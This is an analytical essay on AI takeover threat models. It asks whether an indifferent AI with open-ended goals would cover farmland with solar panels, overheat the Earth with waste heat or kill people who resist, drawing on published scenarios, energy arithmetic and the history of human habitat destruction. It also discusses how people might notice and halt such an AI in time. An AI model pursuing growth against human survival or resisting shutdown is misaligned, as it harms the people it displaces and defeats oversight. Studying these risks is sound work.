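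Language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common in homes and on streets. People befriend the robots, and some countries grant them legal rights. AI systems advise politicians and then stand for office themselves. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost everything of economic value, so they become the main consumers as well as producers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines is more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up. People protest, but by now they have little money and few votes, and most of them starve.

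The table lists the story's assumptions. The last row comes from a separate scenario in the same paper, in which AI systems do intend to kill people.

| Assumption | What it requires | Nanotechnology? |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in business and politics | More capable software | No |
| Robots do nearly all valuable physical work | Cheap, skilful robots in enormous numbers | No |
| Industry runs and repairs itself without people | Autonomous mines, factories and power stations | No |
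| Robots own property, vote and hold office | New laws in many countries | No |
| Machines displace farming | Land that earns more under panels than under crops | No |
| People can't stop it | Machines with more political power and more force | No |
| AI harvests living things to build carbon-based AI | A way to make computers from living matter | Probably |

So in the industrial scenario, autonomous factories lead to extinction without universal conversion. Its timetable is much too early, though a delay of ten or twenty years wouldn't affect the logic. Critch and Tsimerman have robots becoming commonplace from 2027, until they make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities. In a city of 10 million people, that would be about 200,000 robots, more than 12 times as many as the world made in 2025.

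The political assumptions are more doubtful than the technical ones. An economy productive enough to replace human workers could easily feed them, so they would starve only if nobody with enough power chose to feed them. Governments almost everywhere would also have to let farming collapse, because even a few that protected it could keep a lot of people alive.

### What slow growth changes

Until machines can do every necessary job, an agent that wants industrial growth needs people. During the stage of AI-directed labour, people do all the physical work and could stop working. Even large-scale robot production would start with a human workforce. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The agent therefore has to pay its workers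 and keep them alive, and has good reason not to alarm them.

Specialised supply chains have another weakness that universal conversion would not have. A robot factory that can't make its own reducers stops when the reducers stop arriving. Jones observes that damage to one link can do a lot of harm when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He is discussing AI attacks on human systems, but the point also applies to an industrial system that people want to halt.

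People would also have more time to notice. Suppose they recognise the danger when an agent's industry reaches 1% of today's world capacity, and can do little about it once that industry reaches 50%. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours |
| 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 1 year | 5 years and 8 months |
| 2 years | 11 years |

People might have only an afternoon to respond to an AI with Drexler's machines, but they would have years if it relied on ordinary factories. That is long enough to pass laws, cut off supplies or shut down the AI. These thresholds are arbitrary, though, and people might not recognise the danger at 1%. Mines and factories look much the same whether they are run for a company or for an AI with its own goals. In the early years they would also bring cheaper goods, tax revenue and, while the building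 boom lasted, many jobs.

### Would people fight back?

In a reply to Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill, the writer John Clark Levin says he thinks people are unlikely to die as passive victims of industrial growth. For billions to die that way, an AI would have to take all power from people almost instantly. It would also have to care about them just enough to avoid killing them during the takeover, even if killing them were easier, but too little to mind killing them by accident afterwards. Levin considers this combination improbable. People who saw their surroundings becoming unlivable would resist desperately. Either they would stop the AI before it became too strong, or it would set out to exterminate them as a threat. Levin therefore expects a takeover attempt to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone.

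This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would pave over the world while people watched. Critch and Tsimerman's own story partly supports it, since some of their protesters turn violent and the machines kill them as pests. But Levin's argument only reduces the chance that people die without resisting. If they resist and lose, the indifferent agent has a reason to kill them that it didn't have before.

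Growth might also have many human supporters, who each gain from their own part of it, whereas Levin pictures people on one side and an AI on the other. Critch made a version of this argument earlier, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept an economy that gradually stops serving humans, and to gain power from it until machines replace them too. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%. These personal forecasts rest partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, some of whom told him that humanity probably deserved to be replaced.

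Most supporters wouldn't need such extreme views. A landowner who leases fields to a solar company, or a minister who wants a stronger army, can help bring about an outcome neither wants. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and "Someone would say yes." Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, also describes restraint as unstable under competition.

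In a comment on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader objects that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They might not agree that extinction is coming, or on what to do about it. This seems right, and slow growth would give them longer to reach agreement. They could also ask for rules that protect farmland and limit pollution, rather than a halt to growth. Such rules would cost industry much less, so more governments might accept them.

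Such rules last only while somebody can enforce them. In an economy that doubles every year, a country or company that starts two years early has four times the industry of its rivals. If the leader rejects the farmland rules, the others have to act before the gap becomes too wide for them to enforce the rules, which may be well before anyone goes hungry.

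## Energy: land, sunlight and waste heat

An economy that doubles its factories needs roughly twice the energy to run them. Energy is about as broadly useful as a resource can be, since mining, smelting, computing, transport and probably every other physical project need it. Some conversions also lose very little energy. A good electric motor turns more than 90% of its electricity into motion, and an electric heater turns all of it into heat.

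Turning heat back into electricity or motion is much harder. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the standard formula for the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

1 − T₁/T₂.

Here T₂ is the temperature of the heat source and T₁ that of its surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). If cooling water leaves a data centre at 60°C and the air outside is at 20°C, even a perfect engine could turn only 12% of the heat into work. Nearly all the energy anyone uses on Earth therefore ends up as waste heat, which has little further use and must be radiated into space.

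An agent that wants a lot of energy could harm people by taking over the places where it collects the energy, or by using so much that it overheats the planet.

### Burning the biosphere or collecting sunlight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that the Earth's surface holds too much energy for an indifferent agent to ignore. They write that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre contains on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as the same area receives from ten days of sunlight.

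Conversion losses make the gap a little wider. Suppose a power station turns 35% of the energy in wood into electricity. A solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, according to Clamons in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Burning everything on a square metre then yields 35 megajoules of electricity. A panel on the same square metre yields 2 megajoules a day, so it catches up in less than 18 days. Over 25 years it produces about 500 times as much.

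Living matter does have the advantage of being available immediately. An agent with a furnace can burn a forest today, whereas solar panels need mines and factories first, and Binder estimated that solar power takes about 19 months to produce enough to replace its own equipment. A very impatient agent, or one cut off from other supplies, might burn the forest. An agent clearing land for panels might burn the trees too, but it would have felled them because they blocked the sunlight.

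A human body contains roughly 500 megajoules of chemical energy, which a square metre of solar panel would supply in about eight months. An agent therefore has very little reason to want people's bodies for their energy, and much more reason to want the land they live on.

### One hectare of wheat

A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so it receives about 10¹¹ joules of sunlight a day, or an average of 1,160 kilowatts. If 20%-efficient panels covered all of it, they would produce about 230 kilowatts on average. Allowing for paths and equipment, a rough figure is 200 kilowatts. Solar farms often leave wide gaps between the rows, which might halve the output.

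The hectare could grow 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which is a good European harvest and about twice the world average. At 14 megajoules a kilogram, that is an average of 3.6 kilowatts of food energy. A person needs about 100 watts, so the field could feed about 36 people if they ate only wheat and wasted none. At the world average yield, it could feed about 16.

The panels therefore collect about 55 times as much energy as the wheat. This is roughly what we should expect. Casey Handmer, who reviewed the article for Clamons, estimates that the best plants are about 1% efficient when they are growing fastest. The wheat's efficiency is only 0.3%, because grain is only part of the plant and the field is bare for part of the year.

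At $50 a megawatt-hour, the panels would earn about $88,000 a year, while the wheat might sell for $2,000. If the panels cost $1.4 million and lasted indefinitely, the agent would break even at a discount rate of about 6%, so they would be worth building at 5% but not at 10%. The lost wheat hardly changes this result, so an agent that counted only its own gains would treat the field as almost free, even though it feeds 36 people.

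Solar panels and farming can sometimes share a field. Clamons notes that many crops grow better with some shade and that sheep do well among panels. An indifferent agent would have no reason of its own to leave gaps for crops, but it might do so if the law required it or if the farmer refused to sell otherwise.

### How far the land would go

Sunlight is plentiful. Clamons estimates that all the world's solar panels, crops, forests and plankton together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. Farms and wild plants compete for land, water and nutrients rather than sunlight, and solar farms compete with both for land.

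The table shows how much power an agent could get by covering whole regions at 200 kilowatts a hectare. For comparison, the world used about 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.3 terawatts (trillion watts), according to the International Energy Agency's forecast *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. For total energy use, including fuel for heating, transport and industry, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a figure of about 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts.

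| Area under panels | Average output | Compared with total energy use today |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 km² (about the size of Tunisia) | 3.3 TW | One sixth |
| 1 million km² (Egypt) | 20 TW | The same |
| 9 million km² (the Sahara) | 180 TW | 9 times |
| 149 million km² (all land) | 3,000 TW | 150 times |

An agent could start with deserts, where it would displace few people. Covering the Sahara alone with solar panels would let energy use double about three times from today's level. Those doublings would take more than a century at 2% annual growth, but only about three years if industry doubled every year, as it might with automated factories. After just over seven doublings from today's level, the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

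Solar power can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Clamons calculates that if it did, it would match today's electricity demand around 2040 and by about 2070 would need more sunlight than the Earth receives.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

An agent with another source of energy, such as nuclear fusion, wouldn't need so much land, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. The Earth stays at a steady temperature when it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. A surface facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. The globe has four times the area of a flat disc of the same width, so the average over its whole surface is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238.

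A warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines release an extra *Q* watts per square metre, the surface has to warm until it radiates that much more. Starting from today's average of 288 K (15°C), Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1].

People use 20 terawatts today, which comes to 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat currently contributes almost nothing to global warming. Its contribution would grow with energy use.

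| World energy use | Heat released, W/m² | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 K | 0 |
| 2,000 TW | 4 | 1.2 K | 6.6 |
| 10,400 TW | 20 | 6 K | 9.0 |
| 20,000 TW | 39 | 11 K | 10.0 |
| 88,000 TW | 172 | 42 K | 12.1 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K and 42 K as warming thresholds. Ecological models that account for how species depend on one another suggest that rapid warming of about 6 K might collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 42 K, so much water vapour might reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans. Balbi and Lingam also cite research on heat stress suggesting that about 12 K would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals.

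These warming figures are probably too low because they ignore feedbacks. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square metre, to warm the Earth by about 3 K in the long run. If waste heat had a similar effect, warming would reach the 6 K threshold at an energy use of about 4,000 terawatts, roughly one and a half doublings sooner.

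Large errors in the physics therefore make little difference to the timing. If Balbi and Lingam had overestimated the heat by a factor of ten, growth could continue for only 3.3 more doublings. They calculate that a civilisation whose energy use grew by 1% a year, starting from humanity's level in 1800, would make its planet dangerously hot in less than 1,000 years. Starting from today's level, waste heat would cause 6 K of warming, excluding feedbacks, in about 630 years at 1% annual growth, 210 years at 3% and nine years if energy use doubled annually.

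Solar panels on land could supply at most about 3,000 terawatts, so an agent that relied on them would run out of land before it reached either threshold. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates, the world's resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium would last only about ten years at 2,000 terawatts. The carbon dioxide from burning the fossil fuels would also do far more damage than the heat.

Fusion could supply far more energy. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the oceans contain more than 20 million times as much energy in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as all the remaining coal, oil and gas. At 20,000 terawatts, the deuterium would last about 25 million years. Companies are still trying to make fusion commercial, so using it would depend on new technology, though not on molecular nanotechnology.

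### Data centres and the heat limit

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 1.7% of all electricity. Their consumption would have to double about 15 times to reach 2,000 terawatts, at which point waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 1 K before feedbacks.

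In April 2026, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November it had raised its projection to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Under either projection, data centres' energy use would about double in five years.

| Pace of growth | Rate a year | Time to reach 2,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| The IEA's November projection to 2030 | 16% | About 73 years |
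| All data centres in 2025 | 17% | About 67 years |
| AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 50% | About 26 years |
| Doubling annually | 100% | About 15 years |

None of these is a forecast, since nobody knows how long any of the rates could last. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. It says shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment limit faster growth.

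Solar power could easily keep up with data centres' growing demand for now. The IEA forecasts in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* that solar output will rise by more than 600 terawatt-hours a year, about six times the growth in data-centre demand. That power won't necessarily go to data centres, and many American developers plan to burn gas on site.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat could bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. But they take that rate from data centres and apply it to all the energy the world uses. If only data centres grew that fast, reaching the boiling point would take about a century by the same calculation. Their separate computer simulation does distinguish AI from everything else, and in it solar panels cover the land by about 2100. They conclude that the obvious next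 step is to collect solar power in space. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which stands to gain from this, though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

### A 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that the Earth could pass a critical heat threshold in less than 6.5 years. They start from the 0.3°C of warming that they think remains before global temperatures reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. They multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, which gives a "buffer" of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates, so the buffer would last 6.5 years.

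This calculation doesn't include AI's heat. The surplus comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu describe AI's waste heat as "currently a minor factor". Going by the IEA's figures, data centres using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would release 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, less than one five-thousandth of the annual surplus. If they had been using that much from the beginning, their heat would bring the deadline forward by about nine hours.

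Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which AI's heat shortens the countdown to four or five years. Even the five-year case would require AI to release an average of about 200 terawatts throughout the period. That is ten times the world's current energy use, more than 3,000 times what data centres used in 2025, and far above anything in the IEA's projections.

The threshold is also doubtful. Climate scientists generally expect damage to increase as the planet warms, and don't expect ecosystems everywhere to collapse at 1.5°C. The countdown is a reason to worry about greenhouse gases, including those from gas turbines at data centres, but it is poor evidence that computers will soon overheat the Earth.

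### Ways round the limit

Balbi and Lingam see three likely futures for a species whose energy use keeps growing: it causes its own extinction, it stops growing, or it moves its industry into space. An agent with an open-ended goal would have no reason of its own to stop growing, and it could delay reaching the heat limit in several ways.

One way to limit waste heat is to use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), an earlier paper by Zhu and Zhu, considers solar and wind power safe for this reason. Balbi and Lingam show that solar panels can still add heat, because a dark panel also absorbs light that the ground would have reflected.

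Suppose desert sand reflects 40 of every 100 joules of sunlight, while a solar panel reflects 10 and turns 20 into electricity. The panel absorbs 30 joules more than the sand did, all of which eventually become heat. The agent therefore adds 1.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity, about half as much as a nuclear power station would release. The true figure is somewhat lower because the atmosphere would have absorbed some of the light the sand reflected. Panels over a forest that reflects 10% of sunlight would add no heat.

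An agent would displace the fewest people by building solar panels in deserts, but that is also where panels add the most heat. Panels would add less heat at sea, because the water is already dark, and nobody lives there. But building at sea is harder, and the panels would shade plankton, which do about half of the world's photosynthesis. Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat directly, though Balbi and Lingam consider it an open question whether these sources could supply a civilisation that kept growing.

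Computing could become much more efficient. Zhu and Zhu report that today's chips typically release about 100,000 times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Closing that gap would allow about 17 doublings of computation without any extra heat, but it would not reduce the heat from other industries, such as steelmaking.

Energy use can rise even as efficiency improves. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. People use AI more as it improves, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. A more efficient agent would need less energy to achieve a limited goal, but if its goal were open-ended, it would get more out of every joule and so have at least as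 much reason to collect more energy.

An agent could also shade the Earth, for example with reflective particles in the atmosphere or screens in space. It would have to block about 1.6% of sunlight to offset the heat from 2,000 terawatts. Offsetting 20,000 terawatts would take about 16%, which would deprive crops and solar panels of light.

Moving industry into space avoids the problem of waste heat on Earth, provided the agent uses the energy there, because beaming the power back would bring the heat back too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that an agent might also find it easier to run and cool computers in space. A solar panel in constant sunlight there receives about 12 times as much sunlight as one at an average site on the ground. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres into orbit.

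Cooling is difficult in a vacuum because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu point out that large data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres, and they doubt that computing in orbit could relieve the Earth of much heat. But the solar panels may be a bigger difficulty than the radiators, because they need more area. A flat radiator at 27°C that emits from both sides needs about 1.1 square kilometres to shed a gigawatt, while solar panels with 20% efficiency would need about 3.7 square kilometres to supply it.

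Zhu and Zhu also note that a launch releases heat on Earth, which the data centre has to offset by doing computing in orbit that would otherwise have released heat on Earth. If launching each kilogram takes 300 megajoules of fuel, and each kilogram in orbit supports 30 watts of computing, this would take about four months. The cost of rockets and of repairing hard-to-reach machines would probably matter more to the agent.

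An indifferent agent has reason to take any of these measures only if they bring it more energy or keep its machines working. Computer chips often run at 70 or 80°C, so outdoor air 12 K hotter would make them harder to cool but wouldn't stop them. Energy use could double about three times between Balbi and Lingam's two thresholds. During those doublings, the agent might have little trouble running its machines, while people in much of the world could no longer survive the heat outdoors.

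## Human land use as a test of partial conversion

People have already made large parts of the Earth unlivable for other species, and they did it with poor conversion technology. To grow wheat on a hillside, they have to clear the land, sow it and wait most of a year for a few tonnes of grain per hectare. The human economy is also the only observed case of capable agents with varied goals spreading across a planet. The extent of habitat loss in this case suggests that partial, slow and laborious conversion is not enough to protect habitats from such agents.

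### How much people have taken

The *Global Assessment* (2019) from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, concluded that people had significantly altered 75% of the land and 66% of the ocean. According to Scientific American, food production is a large part of the reason, because crops and livestock take up more than a third of the land surface and 75% of freshwater resources. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* estimates that livestock production alone occupies over a quarter of the land.

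The farming figures are more reliable than the 75%, because they rest largely on national land-use statistics. The 75% is an estimate of how much land people have altered, which researchers make by combining maps of farms, roads, towns and other signs of human activity. It includes grazed grassland and logged forest where many species still live.

Biomass gives another measure. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of organisms, counting only carbon so that water content wouldn't distort the comparison. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly half as much as before civilisation, and crops contain only about 10 billion. People have therefore removed something like 45 tonnes of plant carbon for every tonne now in their crops. They used some of the plants for timber and fuel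 and cleared some for pasture, but farmers burned a lot of them where they stood. In the Bit Universe, an agent did more damage per useful change when its conversion was less efficient, and something similar seems to have happened here.

Mammals show the shift most clearly. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) updates the earlier census and extends it back to 1850. The table gives live weight. Its present figure for wild mammals comes from the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the study's lead author works.

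| Millions of tonnes | 1850s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | about 200 | about 60 |
| People and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |

The total mass of the world's mammals has nearly tripled since the 1850s, although the mass of wild mammals has fallen sharply. Farmers replaced antelopes with cattle by taking the land and feeding its plants to the cattle, not by converting the antelopes themselves.

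The historical figures rest on limited data, and the study's abstract states only that the weight of wild mammals has more than halved. Researchers also dispute the present total. A 2023 census by the Weizmann Institute of Science estimated that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and all wild land mammals about 20 million. Critics extrapolated from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) answers that about 85% of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method implies unreasonably large populations. Even if the 55 million tonne estimate is correct, livestock would outweigh those 158 species by more than 11 to 1.

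Estimates for the time before people spread across the world are much less reliable. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild land mammals has fallen sevenfold since then, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many people who repeat such comparisons ignore how uncertain the starting figure is.

The number of threatened species depends on who is counting and how. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assesses species one at a time for its Red List. Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) reports that in December the IUCN classed 50,633 of 180,090 assessed species as threatened, or 28%. In July 2019 the IUCN had classed 28,338 of 105,732 as threatened, or 27%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). The count rose mostly because the IUCN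 assessed more species, so the rise doesn't show that the danger has nearly doubled.

IPBES extrapolated its better-known figure of a million threatened species. It took the share of threatened species in well-studied groups, about a quarter, assumed a tenth for insects, and applied these shares to an estimated 8 million species, most of which nobody has described.

Populations can shrink a great deal before a species disappears. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports an average fall of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across thousands of vertebrate species. In an average of this kind, a fall from 100 animals to 10 can count as much as a fall from a million to 100,000, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% of the animals have gone.

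### Harm that nobody intended

IPBES also ranked the causes of these losses, according to Dialogue Earth's *Global biodiversity is collapsing, warn scientists*. Changes in how people use land and sea did the most damage, followed by the direct exploitation of plants and animals, climate change, pollution and then invasive species. Only direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, requires people to want the organism itself, so the other causes can wipe out a species that nobody has any use for.

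Farming harms freshwater mussels and snails, though few of the farmers responsible are trying to harvest them. Tierwelt reports that IUCN has now assessed 5,586 of these species and considers 44% threatened, mainly because of pollution and the removal of water, especially for farming.

Climate change can damage even habitats that nobody wants. People have almost no use for Antarctic sea ice, yet IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) reports a projection that changes in the ice will halve the number of emperor penguins by the 2080s.

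However, direct exploitation ranks second, and IPBES ranked it first at sea because of fishing. People do take living things apart for their matter when it is worth the effort, which is consistent with the weak premise.

### The Yangtze river dolphin

The baiji, or Yangtze river dolphin, lived only in the Yangtze and its connected lakes and rivers, whose basin was also home to several hundred million people. Researchers estimated that about 400 remained around 1980. Surveys in the late 1990s found as few as 13. In late 2006 Samuel Turvey and colleagues searched the main river between Yichang and Shanghai for six weeks in two boats and found none. They concluded in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* (2007) that the dolphin was probably extinct.

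They thought the main cause was probably accidental capture by fishermen. Fishermen laid rolling hooks, long lines of closely spaced bare hooks that snag passing fish, and these snagged dolphins too. Such gear caused at least half of the known deaths in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, illegal fishing with electric current accounted for about 40%. These shares are rough because they are based on found carcasses.

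Other industries made things worse. Ships struck dolphins and filled the river with noise, a serious problem for an almost blind animal that navigated by echolocation. Dams and sluices cut the river off from lakes where fish bred, and factories and farms polluted the water. Each activity brought somebody a net gain in fish, freight, electricity or crops, and none of those gains depended on the dolphin dying.

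Some people did hunt the baiji for meat and leather in the late 1950s. But by the end of the 1980s Chinese law fully protected it, and conservationists planned to move the survivors to a quiet oxbow lake. They moved one animal there in 1995, and it died the following year. So the river's users harmed the dolphin without wanting to, and official goodwill didn't save it.

The Yangtze finless porpoise, which lives in the same river, has done better so far. Its numbers had fallen to about 1,000 by 2017. In 2021 China began a ten-year ban on fishing in the river, which put more than 200,000 fishermen out of work, and a survey in 2022 estimated about 1,250 porpoises. The government had to stop a profitable activity to achieve this modest recovery.

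### Sparing out of concern and sparing because of cost

Conservation has had many other successes. The Iberian lynx has recovered from a few hundred animals to a few thousand, according to the University of Cambridge's *Conservation efforts are bringing species back from the brink*, which describes a review of more than 67,000 animal species. The BBC's *Green turtle bounces back from brink in conservation 'win'* reports that green turtles are increasing after decades in which people guarded eggs, released hatchlings and reduced accidental capture in nets. The Arabian oryx, which hunters had wiped out in the wild by the 1970s, now has more than 1,200 wild adults because zoos and governments bred and released it. But the review described by Cambridge found six times as many species declining as improving.

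These animals recovered because some people cared about them enough to give something up, which an indifferent agent wouldn't do. To learn what partial conversion protects by itself, we need to look at places and species that people left alone because using them wasn't worthwhile.

In southern New England, for example, farmers had cleared well over half of the forest by the middle of the nineteenth century. Canals and railways then brought cheap grain from the Midwest, where the soil was better, and many farmers abandoned their stony fields. Trees now cover most of the land again. The poorest land went out of use first, which is Ricardo's pattern in reverse. The forest came back without anyone needing to care about it, but farmers were ploughing up the Midwestern prairie at the same time.

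Better yields can also spare land. World cereal production has more than tripled since 1961 on only slightly more land. Higher yields spare land when demand is limited, as it is for bread, but they wouldn't keep an agent with an open-ended goal from using more land.

Parks are harder to classify because they partly reflect concern for nature and partly reflect low demand for the land. Governments had protected 17.6% of the world's land and inland water by 2024. *Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2011) compared protected land in 147 countries with unprotected land that was similar in features such as slope and distance from roads. Protection reduced clearing in 75% of the countries. But in about 80% of them, accounting for these features cut the estimated effect by half or more, because governments tend to protect land that people were less likely to clear anyway.

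If a resource is spared only because it is hard to exploit, it loses that protection when exploiting it becomes easier. Sei whales prefer deep water far from land, which once made them hard to catch. Whalers began hunting them heavily as blue and fin whales became scarce. Nitnaware reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* that the hunt peaked between the 1950s and 1970s, when new technology made offshore whaling more efficient. By the mid-1970s, only about 15,000 mature sei whales remained. In the net-gain formula, *c* had fallen and the better sources had run out, so whalers turned to a source they had previously passed over.

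International bans then protected the whales, since their remoteness no longer could. There are now about 45,000 mature sei whales, though this may still be 50–70% below the number in 1956. Ships and fishing gear still kill some by accident.

### Where the analogy fails

Human land use shows that agents can destroy habitats on a very large scale without anything close to total fungibility, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want to. Human demand for land grew partly because the population rose from about 600 million in 1700 to over 8 billion in 2023. People also wanted more meat as they grew richer, and they competed with their neighbours. An AI may have none of these reasons to expand.

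People's goals are also less varied than they appear, because people with very different ambitions all need to eat. Farming covers more than a third of the land, whereas towns and roads cover a few per cent at most. Most of the damage therefore reflects a shared need for food, which an AI wouldn't have. Energy could play a similar role for machines, as the comparison between wheat and solar panels suggested, but that conclusion is based on energy calculations, not on the history of farming.

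The extinction record also doesn't suggest that habitat loss would normally drive humans extinct. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild over 520 years, about 1% of those known. Many of these lived on a single island or in a few lakes. People, like rats and unlike river dolphins, can live in many habitats, including deserts, rainforests and the Arctic. They can also build shelters, store food and move.

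But a species can survive and still suffer a catastrophe. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. If the human population fell by 70%, there would be nearly 6 billion fewer people. Numerous species can also go extinct. North America once had perhaps 3 to 5 billion passenger pigeons, but hunters and loggers had wiped them out by 1914.

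People, unlike pigeons, can also organise against whatever threatens them. The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea is about 4 kilometres wide and has had hardly any farming since 1953, because soldiers and landmines make the land too dangerous to use. Endangered cranes now spend the winter there. The cranes did not make the zone dangerous, but people could deliberately make their own land too dangerous or difficult to be worth taking for an AI. This would work only while they could harm or hinder the AI enough to matter to it.

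In other ways the human record may be too encouraging. Many people care about wildlife, and everyone needs crops, clean water and breathable air. The fishermen whose hooks killed the baiji still needed fish in the river, but an agent that ran on electricity could do without the fish.

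## Whether an indifferent AI would leave the Earth habitable

An agent that has no use for fish, crops or breathable air loses nothing by ruining them, so it would leave them alone only if using their land, light or energy were more trouble than it was worth. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that these resources would probably be worth the trouble. He points out, as he and Benson-Tilsen did when discussing their model, that an indifferent agent can use both the Sun and the living things on Earth, so long as each returns more energy than it takes to get. This is his reply to the common claim that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because the rest of the solar system holds so much more energy.

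Even if the agent has machines to spare, it might gain a lot or a little from using them, and the amount matters if it has even a slight reason to hold back.

### The forests and the Sun

The living matter on the Earth's land holds about ten days' worth of sunlight per square metre, or about 1.5 × 10²² joules in total. That would power the world at today's rate of 20 terawatts for 24 years, but an agent using 10,000 terawatts would exhaust it in 17 days. So the forests would be worth most to an agent just starting out, when it would have few furnaces and might still need people to do the work.

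Soares thinks even a small gain would be worth having, because extra energy now could speed up the agent's thinking or its space probes. The universe is expanding, so a probe that leaves earlier can reach more galaxies before they recede out of range.

The Sun is a much larger prize. An agent could surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all of a star's light. Yudkowsky works out what the agent would lose by leaving a hole in the shell so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The Earth's radius *R* is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 million, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

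πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford to. As some readers objected, Arnault gives a lot more than that to charity, but he gives it to causes he cares about, which is Yudkowsky's point.

Soares writes that the Earth would freeze in a Dyson sphere's shadow, but that depends on where the agent sends its waste heat. The shell has to get rid of as much energy as it absorbs, and if it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. Plants can't grow on infrared, so crops would fail whether or not the Earth froze.

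This danger is also a long way off, because world energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. In Balbi and Lingam's model, an agent that stayed on Earth would cause about 6 K of warming through waste heat after only nine doublings. The waste heat would therefore ruin the climate long before the agent darkened the sky, unless the agent moved its industry into space early.

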